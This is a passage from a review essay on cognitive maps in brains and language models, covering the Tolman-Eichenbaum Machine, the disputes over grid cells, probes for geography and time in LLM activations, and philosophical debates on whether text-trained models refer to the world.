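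The model also predicted something new, which is more impressive than matching cells that were already known. When an animal enters a different room, its place cells seem to move their place fields at random. In the model, a combined unit needs input from both a location code and an observation, so its field can move only to places where the right location units are active. Whittington, Muller and colleagues checked this in existing recordings of place cells and grid cells. They measured how active each grid cell was at the centre of each place field, then correlated these values across two environments. The correlation was 0.32 for 115 pairs of cells in rats and 0.27 for 64 pairs in mice, both higher than expected by chance. In the model it was about 0.31. This is some evidence that the brain also separates the structure of a space from its contents.

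### The link with transformers

Engineers developed the transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, without the hippocampus in mind. Yet its main operation, called attention, is closely related to the memory retrieval just described, as Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, show. Attention compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, and returns an average of the earlier tokens' values that favours the best matches:

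output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / Σ exp(q · kⱼ)

For the walk, the query is the current location code, the keys are the earlier location codes and the values are the earlier observations. Suppose the current code has a similarity of 3 to the code stored with the motorbike and 0 to the other three. The motorbike's weight is then e³ / (e³ + 3), or about 0.87, and each of the others gets about 0.04, so the output is mostly "motorbike". The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine does nearly the same, except that it weights memories by the similarities themselves, not their exponentials.

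To use a transformer this way, the researchers computed queries and keys only from location codes, and values only from observations. They let the network look back only at earlier steps and replaced the usual signal for a token's position in the sequence with a learned code that each action updates. The modified transformer also developed grid-like and band-like units.

An ordinary language model lacks that third change. It is given each token's position in the text, but not the position of anything in the space the text describes. So the link doesn't imply that language models keep track of locations as the modified transformer does. The derivation also considers only one step of memory retrieval and leaves out its nonlinear function. Even an exact equivalence would only connect transformers with a model of the hippocampus that, by its creators' account, ignores much of the biology.

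### The dispute over grid-like units

Path integration means keeping track of your position by adding up your movements. In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei reported in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* that networks trained to do this developed grid-like units, and Andrea Banino and colleagues made a similar claim the same year. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues later argued in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that such networks develop hexagonal grids if their units' activity can't be negative. If grids arise this readily, they look like a natural result of learning to navigate.

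In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested whether networks that learn to estimate their position also develop grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs. Most learned to estimate their position to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres square, but few developed even one grid-like unit.

Whether grids appeared depended on how the researchers trained a network to represent its position in its outputs. Grids didn't appear when the network had to give coordinates, or when each output unit had to be active in a simple bump around one place. They appeared when the researchers surrounded each bump with a ring of suppressed activity. With such targets, the outputs for nearby places are alike and those for places somewhat further apart are opposed, which favours inner units whose activity rises and falls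 at regular intervals. The researchers in effect set the spacing of the grid when they chose the width of the bump. When they made the outputs more realistically varied, with bumps of several sizes and more than one per unit, the grids disappeared, but the networks estimated position just as well.

Sorscher's group replied that their theory already explained these results, and treated the criticism as being about fine-tuning. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that they objected to the choice of targets, which had more or less built the grid patterns into the networks.

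Dorrell and Whittington think the field has since largely agreed on an explanation that combines path integration, an accurate code for position, and biological limits, such as firing rates that must be low and non-negative. Schaeffer's group itself later obtained several sets of grid units with different spacings, as in the brain, by adding constraints. But their review also finds that simple place cells are a better code than grid cells when there are more neurons than positions to distinguish. So critics of the original claim were right that learning to path integrate doesn't usually produce a grid without further conditions.

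### What a likeness to the brain can support

Even when a grid does appear, the network may not need it. Dorrell and Whittington describe networks that can keep track of position without their grid-like units. Units with striped activity seem to do the path integration instead. The grid in these networks therefore isn't an exploitable similarity for navigation, even though it looks like a rat's. In mice, by contrast, disrupting grid cells impairs path integration.

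Schaeffer and colleagues caution more generally that a match between a network and a brain doesn't show that the same task shaped both, because different training tasks can have the same best solution and one task can have several good ones. Statistical fit can also mislead. Researchers often score a network by how well a weighted sum of its units predicts brain recordings. In a small comparison, networks with more varied activity scored higher, perhaps only because they provided more patterns to fit with.

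The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine shows that a network can learn a map-like code by reducing prediction error. But whether the code represents anything depends partly on how the network uses it, and comparing the code with recordings from rats can't establish that.

### Graphs and mazes in text

Language models are a harder test, because nobody builds in a location code for the spaces they read about. Early results were discouraging. Ida Momennejad and colleagues subtitled their 2023 evaluation of cognitive maps in language models "No emergent planning". *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) cites that result in proposing a modular architecture for planning. *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) found that models using a cognitive map could handle larger grid worlds than they had seen before, while conventional step-by-step reasoning failed. But none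 of the general-purpose models it tested, which are now several generations old, could learn the method from up to four examples in a prompt.

More recent studies examine the models' internal activations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a square grid and took a random walk from word to neighbouring word. They gave the resulting list to Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, and averaged its activations for each word. These averages gradually formed a grid like the hidden one when plotted along the two directions in which they varied most.

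To measure the match, the researchers added up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words. Suppose "apple", "bird" and "sand" lie in that order along a line. If their activations are 0, 1 and 2, the total is 1 + 1 = 2. If "bird" and "sand" swap activations, it is 4 + 1 = 5. This total fell as the list got longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at naming valid neighbours. Copying earlier neighbours can't explain the improvement. On a ring of 50 words, for example, copying would give an accuracy of 1 − (49/50)⁵⁰, or 64 per cent, after 50 words and 87 per cent after 100, but the model's accuracy followed a different curve.

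When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual weekly cycle still dominated the model's activations, and the new ring appeared only in weaker directions. Even so, the model learned to follow the new order.

The grid may have a simple explanation. Every word in the list comes right after one of its neighbours, so if a word's activation carries some information about the previous word, neighbours will have similar activations. Park and colleagues report a preliminary experiment in which changing the activations along the main directions affected the model's accuracy, which suggests that the model uses the arrangement. But *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduced the arrangement and found that models have trouble using it. A structure can therefore match a graph well and still be of limited use to the system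 that contains it.

Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether models use map-like codes. They gave 11 models short descriptions of relationships, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", and asked about relationships the text only implied. The larger models usually answered correctly, even when the names were random strings of letters.

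The researchers then combined activations from different prompts. For example, they replaced the activations for the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a prompt about another family, in which Eve's mother was Daisy. The models now treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as Eve's daughter, so they must have encoded Beth's place in the family separately from her name. This is the same separation of structure and content as in the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, except that nobody designed these models to have it.

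The models differed from that machine in how they stored the structure. A model that kept a running location for each person would place Carol two generations below Alice in the prompt above, but in the same generation as Alice in the prompt "Alice has mother Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". The researchers moved the activations for "has daughter Carol" from the second prompt into the first. The models mostly still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter, so the transplanted activations seemed to encode only that Carol was Beth's daughter. Qin and colleagues conclude that the models mainly store separate links and combine them when a question requires it, although some answers, especially about families, shifted towards the running-location pattern.

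A list of links can still have the same structure as a family. These experiments come closer than the work on rats to showing that a system uses such a structure, because the changes produced specific, predictable wrong answers. But most of the experiments changed who occupied which position rather than how the positions were related.

Editing the stored information that leads from a position to a name made models output that Alice's daughter was Beth but that Beth's mother was Daisy. An ordinary paper family tree could not produce this contradiction, because it represents both relations with a single line between Alice and Beth, whereas the models relied on separate pieces of stored information for each. The families were invented for the prompts, so the models' success depended on matching the text, not any real family.

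## Philosophical arguments over whether text training can give content about the world

Alice, Beth and Carol existed only in the researchers' prompts, so a model that worked out their family tree had matched nothing beyond the text. But much of the text used to train language models is about real things, such as tigers and cities. Philosophers disagree about whether anything inside a text-only model can also be about those things, and much of their disagreement goes back to a thought experiment about an octopus.

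### The octopus and the coconuts

In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable between them. It knows no English, but it is good at noticing statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself. When A writes about coconuts, the octopus seems to have no way of connecting the signal for "coconut" with coconuts, which it has never come across. Bender and Koller think a language model is in the same position, because it learns only from the forms of words.

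They also expected the octopus to fail if A asked something new, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly, and retell the story so that A might never find out that the octopus is answering. This change doesn't affect the argument, which is about what the octopus's signals mean, not how well it chooses them.

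The argument needs more than the fact that the octopus receives nothing but signals. On Hohwy's view, a human brain also receives nothing but signals, yet few people conclude that nobody can think about coconuts. The octopus is connected with coconuts only through what people write about them, so the argument must also assume that such an indirect connection can't give an inner state content about coconuts. Structural similarity might be another source of such content, and as the philosopher Iwan Williams notes, the story is most forceful if causal or informational links are the only possible source.

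### A space shaped like the world

In 2023, Anders Søgaard used structural resemblance to argue, against Bender and Koller, that a computer can probably learn what words refer to from text alone. People's use of language reflects the world they live in, so concepts go together in similar patterns across languages, and even across text and images. A system that learned these patterns from text could arrange words in a space whose structure resembles the world's.

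Suppose the octopus has arranged its signals so that "coconut" and "palm" are 1 unit apart, "coconut" and "shark" 4, and "palm" and "shark" 5. If the differences between coconuts, palms and sharks rank in the same order, only one of the six ways of pairing the signals with the things preserves that order. With thousands of words, someone who had both the arrangement of signals and the arrangement of things could work out from a close match what each signal stood for.

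But the octopus has only the space learned from text. Søgaard's argument gives a good reason to think that text contains enough information to fix what words refer to, which is more than Bender and Koller allowed. It doesn't follow that a system whose signals are arranged in the right way uses that arrangement to deal with coconuts.

Researchers have found that in text-trained networks, activations for colour words are arranged somewhat as the colours are by similarity, and those for place names somewhat as the places are on a map. Williams warns that such a model may match the world only because it matches language. For example, people may write "orange" near "red" more often than near "blue", and orange also looks more like red than like blue. A network that arranged these words only by how people use them would then reproduce some of the order of the colours.

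### Whether the model uses the relations

To decide which match matters, Williams applies Shea's conditions of causal sensitivity and success relevance to the model's activations. His evidence for causal sensitivity comes from Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick, who studied how models name the capital of a country after seeing an example. In some layers, the model added a particular vector to its activation, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in prompts about other countries, it changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Often, though, it only made the right capital more probable, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect.

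If activations were two-dimensional, with "Poland" at (5, 1) and "Warsaw" at (5, 4), adding (0, 3) would lead from the country to its capital. Adding the same vector to "China" at (8, 2) gives (8, 5), which is the right answer only if "Beijing" is there. A model that works this way depends on each capital lying in the same direction from its country. Williams speculates that the model also finds the vector by comparing the two activations in the example, such as those for France and Paris. Unlike the colours of neurons, these relations would affect what the system does. But he thinks researchers have to check each relation separately, since a model could be sensitive to the directions between activations but not to the distances.

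### When Poland moves its capital

Success is harder to assess, because a text-only model never interacts directly with Poland. Williams imagines that the capital officially moves from Warsaw to Kraków. Nobody retrains the model, and for a while most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw because they haven't heard the news. The model also outputs "Warsaw", which fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict the next word.

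Some invented numbers show how far the two tasks can diverge. Suppose that 95 per cent of new sentences naming Poland's capital still say Warsaw and the rest say Kraków. A model that gives Warsaw a probability of 0.95 and Kraków 0.05 has an average loss on that word of

0.95 × (−ln 0.95) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20

A model with up-to-date geography might swap the two probabilities. Its average loss would be

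0.95 × (−ln 0.05) + 0.05 × (−ln 0.95) ≈ 2.85

Further pre-training on these sentences would therefore push the second model towards the wrong capital.

Williams bases his choice between the tasks on Shea's view that a system's tasks depend on what stabilized its behaviour in the past. For example, a frog's task is to catch food, because getting food is what kept its ancestors snapping at small dark things. Training stabilizes a language model's behaviour. Pre-training adjusts the model according to which token came next, whether or not the resulting sentence was true. When developers fine-tune a model on human ratings of honesty and helpfulness, the training can discourage a false answer because it is false. Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of predicting text, while fine-tuning of this kind can give a model the task of answering truthfully.

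The overall task still doesn't determine what a model represents along the way. A purely pre-trained model might use accurate geography as a step towards predicting text. For instance, to continue an essay by somebody who is bad at geography, it could start from the true capitals and then introduce mistakes. Or it might rely only on how often country names and city names occur together. Williams proposes to distinguish these possibilities by adjusting the activations to fit one structure or the other and comparing the effects on performance.

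In the version published in *Mind & Language*, Williams still takes seriously the possibility that text-based models represent the real world. He adds that showing this would require carefully ruling out more deflationary interpretations, such as the view that the activations represent only patterns of words.

### Reference through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic. They start from a puzzle that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 about somebody trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to other meaningless symbols. The equivalent puzzle for language models, which they call the vector grounding problem, is how any of a model's vectors comes to refer to something in the world. They argue that linking a model's vectors for words with its vectors for images wouldn't solve it, because this would only connect some inner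 states with others.

Their answer is a form of teleosemantics with two conditions much like Dretske's: a state must carry information about a thing, and evolution or learning must have selected the state for carrying that information.

They think language models meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. Text connects a model with uranium in a similar way. Williams sees a difficulty, because people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. This is a serious problem if the information has to be about what is present, but less serious for general facts, such as that coconuts float, since people would write different things about coconuts if coconuts sank.

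For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and always prefer the one with fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the preferred answers more probable, and so favours whatever internal states help the model produce them. Those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. A model can have such states and still produce falsehoods, just as a frog's bug detector can misfire.

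In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure. Language models are impressive mostly because of pre-training, so it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since some very simple organisms have states with content. This reply is fair. In a 2026 post about the paper, they also note that fine-tuning has become increasingly central to what language models can do, which somewhat weakens the objection.

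### Whether prediction alone could be enough

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training can sometimes give a model internal states that are about the world. There are far more possible descriptions than situations, so a model can save space by storing the underlying situations instead of every description. For example, if a text expresses each of 100 facts in the same 1,000 styles, it contains 100,000 different sentences. A model could memorize them all, or it could store just 1,100 items, the 100 facts and the 1,000 styles.

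Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict moves from written records of Othello games. It was never given the rules or shown a board, yet researchers found directions in its activations that corresponded to whose disc was on each square. When they edited the activations to change a disc's owner, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

This is good evidence that prediction can produce an inner model of what lies behind a text. It is weaker evidence about reference to things outside the text, because the moves of a game completely determine the position. The record of a legal game can't disagree with the board in the way that the text about Poland disagrees with the facts. Saving space doesn't favour the facts about Poland either. When most writers think that Warsaw is the capital, the most economical explanation of what they write includes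 that belief, whether or not it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are a special case and claim only that pre-training may work this way in limited domains.

They accept an odd consequence of their reliance on history. If an untrained network happened to start with exactly the weights that another network reached through training, the two would answer every question identically, but on their view the untrained network's states would refer to nothing. If a third network reached the same weights through pre-training alone, its states would have only whatever content pre-training can provide. Kiefer and Hohwy, who think content depends on what is inside the system, would presumably treat all three alike. The historical view can explain why a trained network has the states it has, but content of this kind doesn't help predict what the network will do next.

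### Facts, or what people believe

Human judges can prefer a true answer only if they think it is true, which is a problem for any argument that relies on their ratings. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, uses teleosemantics to argue that the activations of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings.

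The example of Poland shows how this differs from representing the facts. After the capital has moved, the model still answers "Warsaw", and whether this counts as success depends on its task and on what the raters know:

| Task | Raters haven't heard about the move | Raters know about the move |
|---|---|---|
| Predict what most people write | Success | Success |
| Agree with the raters | Success | Failure |
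| Name the capital | Failure | Failure |

If the raters haven't heard the news, they will reward "Warsaw" and penalize "Kraków", so training will strengthen the false answer. A pellet doesn't feed a frog however much it looks like a fly, so selection in frogs depends on food itself, whereas the model's training depends on facts only as far as the raters know them. The paper's argument is stronger on this point, at least when raters rely on memory.

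But the conclusion may be too strong. A child might learn the capitals of Europe entirely from a teacher's marks, and her wrong answers would still seem to be about Poland, not the teacher. A teleosemanticist could say that the child has a capacity for forming beliefs with its own evolutionary history, which the model lacks. Raters can also look things up, and if they change their ratings after finding that they were wrong, the facts have affected training by correcting the raters' beliefs. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that understanding worldly matters doesn't require states directed at the world, so its negative conclusion about representation isn't a claim that models are incompetent.

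Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, draw on several theories of representation. They argue that language models meet key conditions from informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories, and that the models' activations refer to objects and can be true or false. They cite probes that read facts about the world from a model's activations, and evidence that models contain inner structures that mirror what they reason about. In the published version, they also discuss the objection that strings of text are no substitute for perception and action.

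The evidence for each theory may not be independent, which would make agreement between them less impressive. Word statistics that mirror the world also carry information about it, so a probe could succeed for the same reason that a structural match exists. The evidence Goldstein and Levinstein cite makes it more plausible that models have states with content, but it doesn't always settle whether that content is about cities or about how city names are used.

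### A model of what, and for whom?

People often use "model" to mean something that somebody can use to learn about something else. Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, takes "language model" in this sense and asks what such a model represents for its users. He compares several views of what determines a model's target, including its similarity to the target and its users' intentions. Neither seems sufficient. Someone who uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels is misusing it, and her intention doesn't make it a map of Brussels. Other philosophers therefore appeal to norms about how people should use a model, and the model's makers may set these norms.

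Ruyant concludes that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts and doesn't directly represent the world. Developers construct this class by removing duplicates, filtering out texts that contain certain words or differ too much from trusted sources, and then fine-tuning the model towards the sort of answer they want. The model mostly generates imaginary members of the class, so Ruyant thinks a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction, although the chatbot's words can have real effects if somebody adopts them.

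This is a sensible account of language models as tools, but it does not address the question about activations. A flight simulator represents flights for its users, but one of its components could also track the machine's temperature. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, also argues that language models are models of their training text. According to Sprevak and Fallon, in *Intro to the Symposium*, Klein still allows that they can represent complex structures, including causal structures in the world, though in much simpler formats than ours.

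Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to the approach of looking for a link between inner states and the world. He thinks grounding begins with an organism's encounters with things that matter to it. A cat tracking a mouse is connected with the mouse without language, and he thinks, like Hutto and Myin, that this connection has no content. A child gets to know cats by seeing, hearing and touching them, and the word "cat" then becomes linked with those encounters. Language models learn how people use the word but have no such encounters to link it with.

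Cojocariu also thinks teleosemantics is less convincing when philosophers extend it from frogs to language models. A frog with a bad detector goes hungry, but a language model that gives a bad answer gets a low score from somebody who has dealt with the world, so the model's connection with the world depends on that person's. He infers that no test carried out in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficiently good command of words.

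The octopus example makes that inference plausible for conversations, but experimenters can also alter a model's activations and see what changes. Uranium is a problem for the emphasis on encounters, because most people know it only through words. Cojocariu could reply that people understand uranium with the help of things they have encountered, such as metal and illness. But then indirect links can account for much of this understanding, and he needs to explain why a person's words can connect to the world indirectly when a model's states can't.

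### What the vehicles could be

None of these arguments identifies the vehicles, the parts of a network that would carry the content. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, thinks that it is a mistake to look for a single kind of vehicle and that weights and activations can both carry content. Within the activations, some content may lie in directions, so that moving one way means "more recent", for example, and some in the distances between activations. Other vehicles may have no structural relation to what they stand for, as when a program assigns an arbitrary number to a token.

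Like Shea, Mallory counts relations between vehicles as structural representation only if some operation uses them, and he argues that attention does. Suppose the current token's query is (2, 0), and two earlier tokens have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). The query's dot products with the keys are 2 and 0, so the first token gets a weight of e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and the second gets about 0.12. If the first key were (0, 1) instead, its length would be the same, but both dot products would be 0 and each token would get a weight of 0.5. Changing the relation between query and key therefore changes what the network does next. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress all earlier input into one running state and have no operation for comparing the vectors of different words.

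Facchin also objects that a space of possible activations is too abstract to be a vehicle, because the network occupies only one point in it at a time. Mallory's argument helps answer this objection. A transformer keeps a separate activation for every token in the text, so when it reads a sentence that mentions both France and Paris, it has activations for both, and attention can compare them. These activations are concrete, related states, though they cover only what the text mentions, and attention responds only to the differences that its weights pick out. The argument makes it easier to see how a language model could meet the causal sensitivity condition, but attention compares activations in the same way whether they match the world or only the statistics of words.

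### Models that see, act or have their results checked

Many current models also receive images, but this changes the argument less than one might expect. A photograph of a coconut is more directly connected to the coconut than a sentence about it, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model also needs the right history of selection. CLIP, an early image model, learned to match pictures with their captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this training selected for anything beyond good matching. Other systems attach an image processor to a language model whose weights stay fixed, so the language model keeps whatever content it already had and gains none from the pictures.

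Connecting a language model to a robot body isn't enough either. In SayCan, a language model divided a request, such as clearing up a spilled drink, into steps that a robot could carry out, but the model didn't learn from whether the robot succeeded. By contrast, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that Google's Gemini Robotics and similar systems learn from combinations of images, language and movements, so training can select inner states because they help produce the right result in the world. Williams's challenge about text-bound models doesn't apply to these systems, although researchers would still have to show which inner structures the systems use.

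Training on checked outcomes makes more difference to the dispute about beliefs. If a computer runs a program that a model has written and rewards the model only when the program works, then what the program does shapes the training directly, whatever human raters think of it. This answers the argument that fine-tuning directs models only towards human beliefs, but only for the things that the check covers. A model could learn a great deal about programs this way without learning anything new about tigers. The people who write the check can also get it wrong, and training will then favour programs that pass a faulty test.

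Tool use can extend such checks to other matters. Suppose Poland's capital and parliament have moved from Warsaw, and an agent that books journeys to the parliament gets a reward only if the traveller arrives there. The agent would get no reward for booking a ticket to Warsaw, even if everyone who trained it believed Warsaw was still the capital. An agent that merely looked up the answer on an outdated website would not be corrected in this way.

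These systems also make it less clear what has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content belongs to the language model, to a separate planning component or to the whole system, including its memory and tools. They also suggest that training may lead a model to track features of the world that don't correspond to any human concept. An experimenter who looked only for a match with countries and capitals would miss those features.

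## World structure found by reading the activations of language models

To test whether a language model has learned where cities are, researchers usually feed in the names of many cities, record the activation each name produces, and compare these activations with the cities' real positions. With one method, representational similarity analysis, they check whether cities that are far apart have activations that are far apart. With the other, probing, they check whether a simple formula can calculate a city's position from its activation.

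In a made-up example, four cities have two-dimensional activations: Madrid is at (0, 0), Paris at (2, 1), Berlin at (5, 1) and Warsaw at (7, 1).

| Pair | True distance | Distance between activations |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin and Warsaw | 520 km | 2.0 |
| Paris and Berlin | 880 km | 3.0 |
| Paris and Madrid | 1,050 km | 2.2 |
| Paris and Warsaw | 1,370 km | 5.0 |
| Madrid and Berlin | 1,870 km | 5.1 |
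| Madrid and Warsaw | 2,290 km | 7.1 |

The six distances allow 15 comparisons of which pair of cities is farther apart. The two columns agree on 14 of these and disagree on whether Paris is closer to Madrid or Berlin, with the activation for Paris being closer to Madrid's. Kendall's tau, a common summary of this agreement, is (14 − 1) / 15, or about 0.87. It would be 1 if every comparison agreed and close to 0 if the match were random.

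For the probe, suppose we use only Madrid, Paris and Warsaw, whose longitudes are about −4, 2 and 21 degrees. The formula that fits them is

longitude = 3.8x − 1.6y − 4

For Berlin the formula gives 13.4 degrees, and the true figure is about 13. We didn't use Berlin to find the formula, so the fit can't be due to memorization. Testing on new examples matters because real activations have thousands of dimensions, and with so many weights to adjust, a probe can fit almost any set of training examples. Researchers usually report a probe's accuracy on new examples as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

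### Word vectors and colour terms

Researchers found patterns of this kind well before large language models. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained small networks to predict either a word from its neighbors or the neighbors from the word. Each word gets one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (2013) had shown that subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding "woman" gives a point very close to "queen". *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) reported that "Madrid" minus "Spain" plus "France" is nearest to "Paris".

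Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 questions like these, on topics such as capitals, currencies and family relations. In one comparison, the better of their two designs got 55 per cent exactly right and the other 24 per cent. They left the three words in the question out of the search for the nearest word, which makes the task easier because the nearest word could otherwise be "king" itself.

Colour allows a stricter test, because there are colour spaces in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) gave 18 common colour words positions in such a space, based on how 51 people had named 330 colour samples. They put each word into the same 366 sentences and averaged the activations it produced, separately for the early language model BERT and two similar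 models. In BERT's best layer, Kendall's tau between the distances in colour space and the distances between activations was 0.24, so about 62 in every 100 comparisons of distances agreed. The match disappeared when they shuffled the colours.

However, fixed word vectors scored 0.23 on the same test, so BERT's more elaborate processing added almost nothing. Probes showed a slightly larger advantage for BERT. Abdou and colleagues also found that a colour word matched less well if it often occurred in set phrases, such as "Red Army", where it has little to do with how anything looks.

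### A map of the world in Llama-2

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract an actual map. They used Meta's Llama-2 models after ordinary pre-training and trained only the probes. (Williams mistakenly says that the language models themselves were trained on a special dataset.) They ran each name through a model, recorded the activation at the name's last token, and tested the probes on names they had set aside.

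| What the probe predicts | R², smallest model | R², largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Location of 39,585 places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Location of 29,997 places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Location of 19,838 places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of 37,539 historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of 31,321 songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Date of 28,389 news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

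These are high scores for models trained only on text, but Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the map might come from the probe. Suppose a model had one unit for each country, active for any place in that country. A probe for longitude could give the Spanish unit a weight of −4, the French one 2 and the Polish one 19, and so put every place near the middle of its country. The model would represent which country each place was in, but the countries' locations would be only in the probe's weights.

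To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with a whole country left out and tested them on that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to get a missing country's direction right but not its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a map of its own, since it might also have units for larger regions that include several countries.

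### What fixed word vectors can do

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, represented each of the same names by averaging the fixed vectors of its words. Probes on these averages reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for location and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, partly because people write about nearby places in similar words. For example, names of places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west have vectors closer to those of American universities.

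Llama-2 still did much better, but mostly because it more often put places in the right country. Guessing the average position of places in the correct country every time would score about 0.96. Barenholtz also tried vectors for Wikipedia articles instead of words, so that two places with the same name have different vectors. These reached 0.79, but half of their predictions were off by more than 2,400 kilometres, compared with about 760 for Llama-2.

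Leaving out a whole continent was a much harder test than leaving out a country, and every set of vectors and activations did worse than predicting the average. The test is not quite fair for longitude, which jumps from 180 to −180 degrees in the Pacific, so a linear probe might fail even if the model represented the globe perfectly. But latitude has no such jump, and the probes failed there too.

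Barenholtz also found that Llama-2's activations contain some geography finer than countries, and that fixed word vectors couldn't supply most of it. He removed from the activations everything that a place's country could predict. A new probe could no longer predict where in the world a place was, but its predictions of latitude within each country correlated with the true values at 0.55, up from 0.35 before the removal. Also removing what the word vectors could predict lowered this only to 0.46. He tested only small models from 2023, and larger ones may contain more.

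### Where the circles come from

Engels and colleagues had found that language models' activations for the days of the week and the months of the year lie roughly on circles. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive such shapes from how often words occur near one another. They begin with a score for each pair of words,

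M = (P₁₂ − P₁P₂) / ½(P₁₂ + P₁P₂)

where P₁₂ is the probability of finding the two words together and P₁ and P₂ are their separate probabilities. The score is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. Simple word-vector models place the words so that the dot product of two vectors is close to the pair's score.

Suppose that the four seasons score 0.6 with themselves, 0.2 with the seasons next to them and −0.2 with the opposite season. The average score is 0.2, and subtracting it centres the vectors and leaves 0.4, 0 and −0.4. The following vectors have exactly these dot products:

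spring (0.63, 0), summer (0, 0.63), autumn (−0.63, 0), winter (0, −0.63)

The four seasons form the corners of a square, in the order of the year. If the score for two months depends only on how many months apart they are, the twelve months form a circle with some smaller ripples. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. If the score for two places depends on the distance between them, a linear probe can recover their coordinates. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in large language models as well as in word vectors, so one would expect some of what Gurnee and Tegmark found from word counts alone.

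The circle of months survived when the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from the counts, which weakens the apparent support for the view that the activations match only text. The circle could survive because many other words vary with the season. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" and "beach" with "August". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar finding, that the arithmetic with "king" and "queen" still works when the corpus no longer contains the relevant pairs together. Karkada and colleagues explain the circle by a hidden variable, the time of year, that affects a large part of the vocabulary. The text has a circular pattern because the year does, so the shape alone can't settle Williams's question of which match explains the network's success.

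A neat shape can appear even when the sequence, such as the chords in a chorale, doesn't describe anything outside itself. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other kinds of symmetry and applies it to 371 chorales by Bach. In vectors learned from which chords occur near each other, the major and minor chords lie on interleaved circles, almost exactly where the theory predicts.

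Their other example is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, recorded activations for 188 objects, including the 85 brightest stars and all 88 constellations, and fitted a linear formula that predicts where objects left out of the fit lie on the sphere of the sky. Storan and colleagues recovered a rougher version of the same sphere from word counts in four old astronomy books. The mean cosine between predicted and true positions was 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. Guides to the sky presumably mention neighbouring constellations together to help readers find them, so the wording of these books follows the layout of the sky unusually closely.

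### Whether vision models find the same structure

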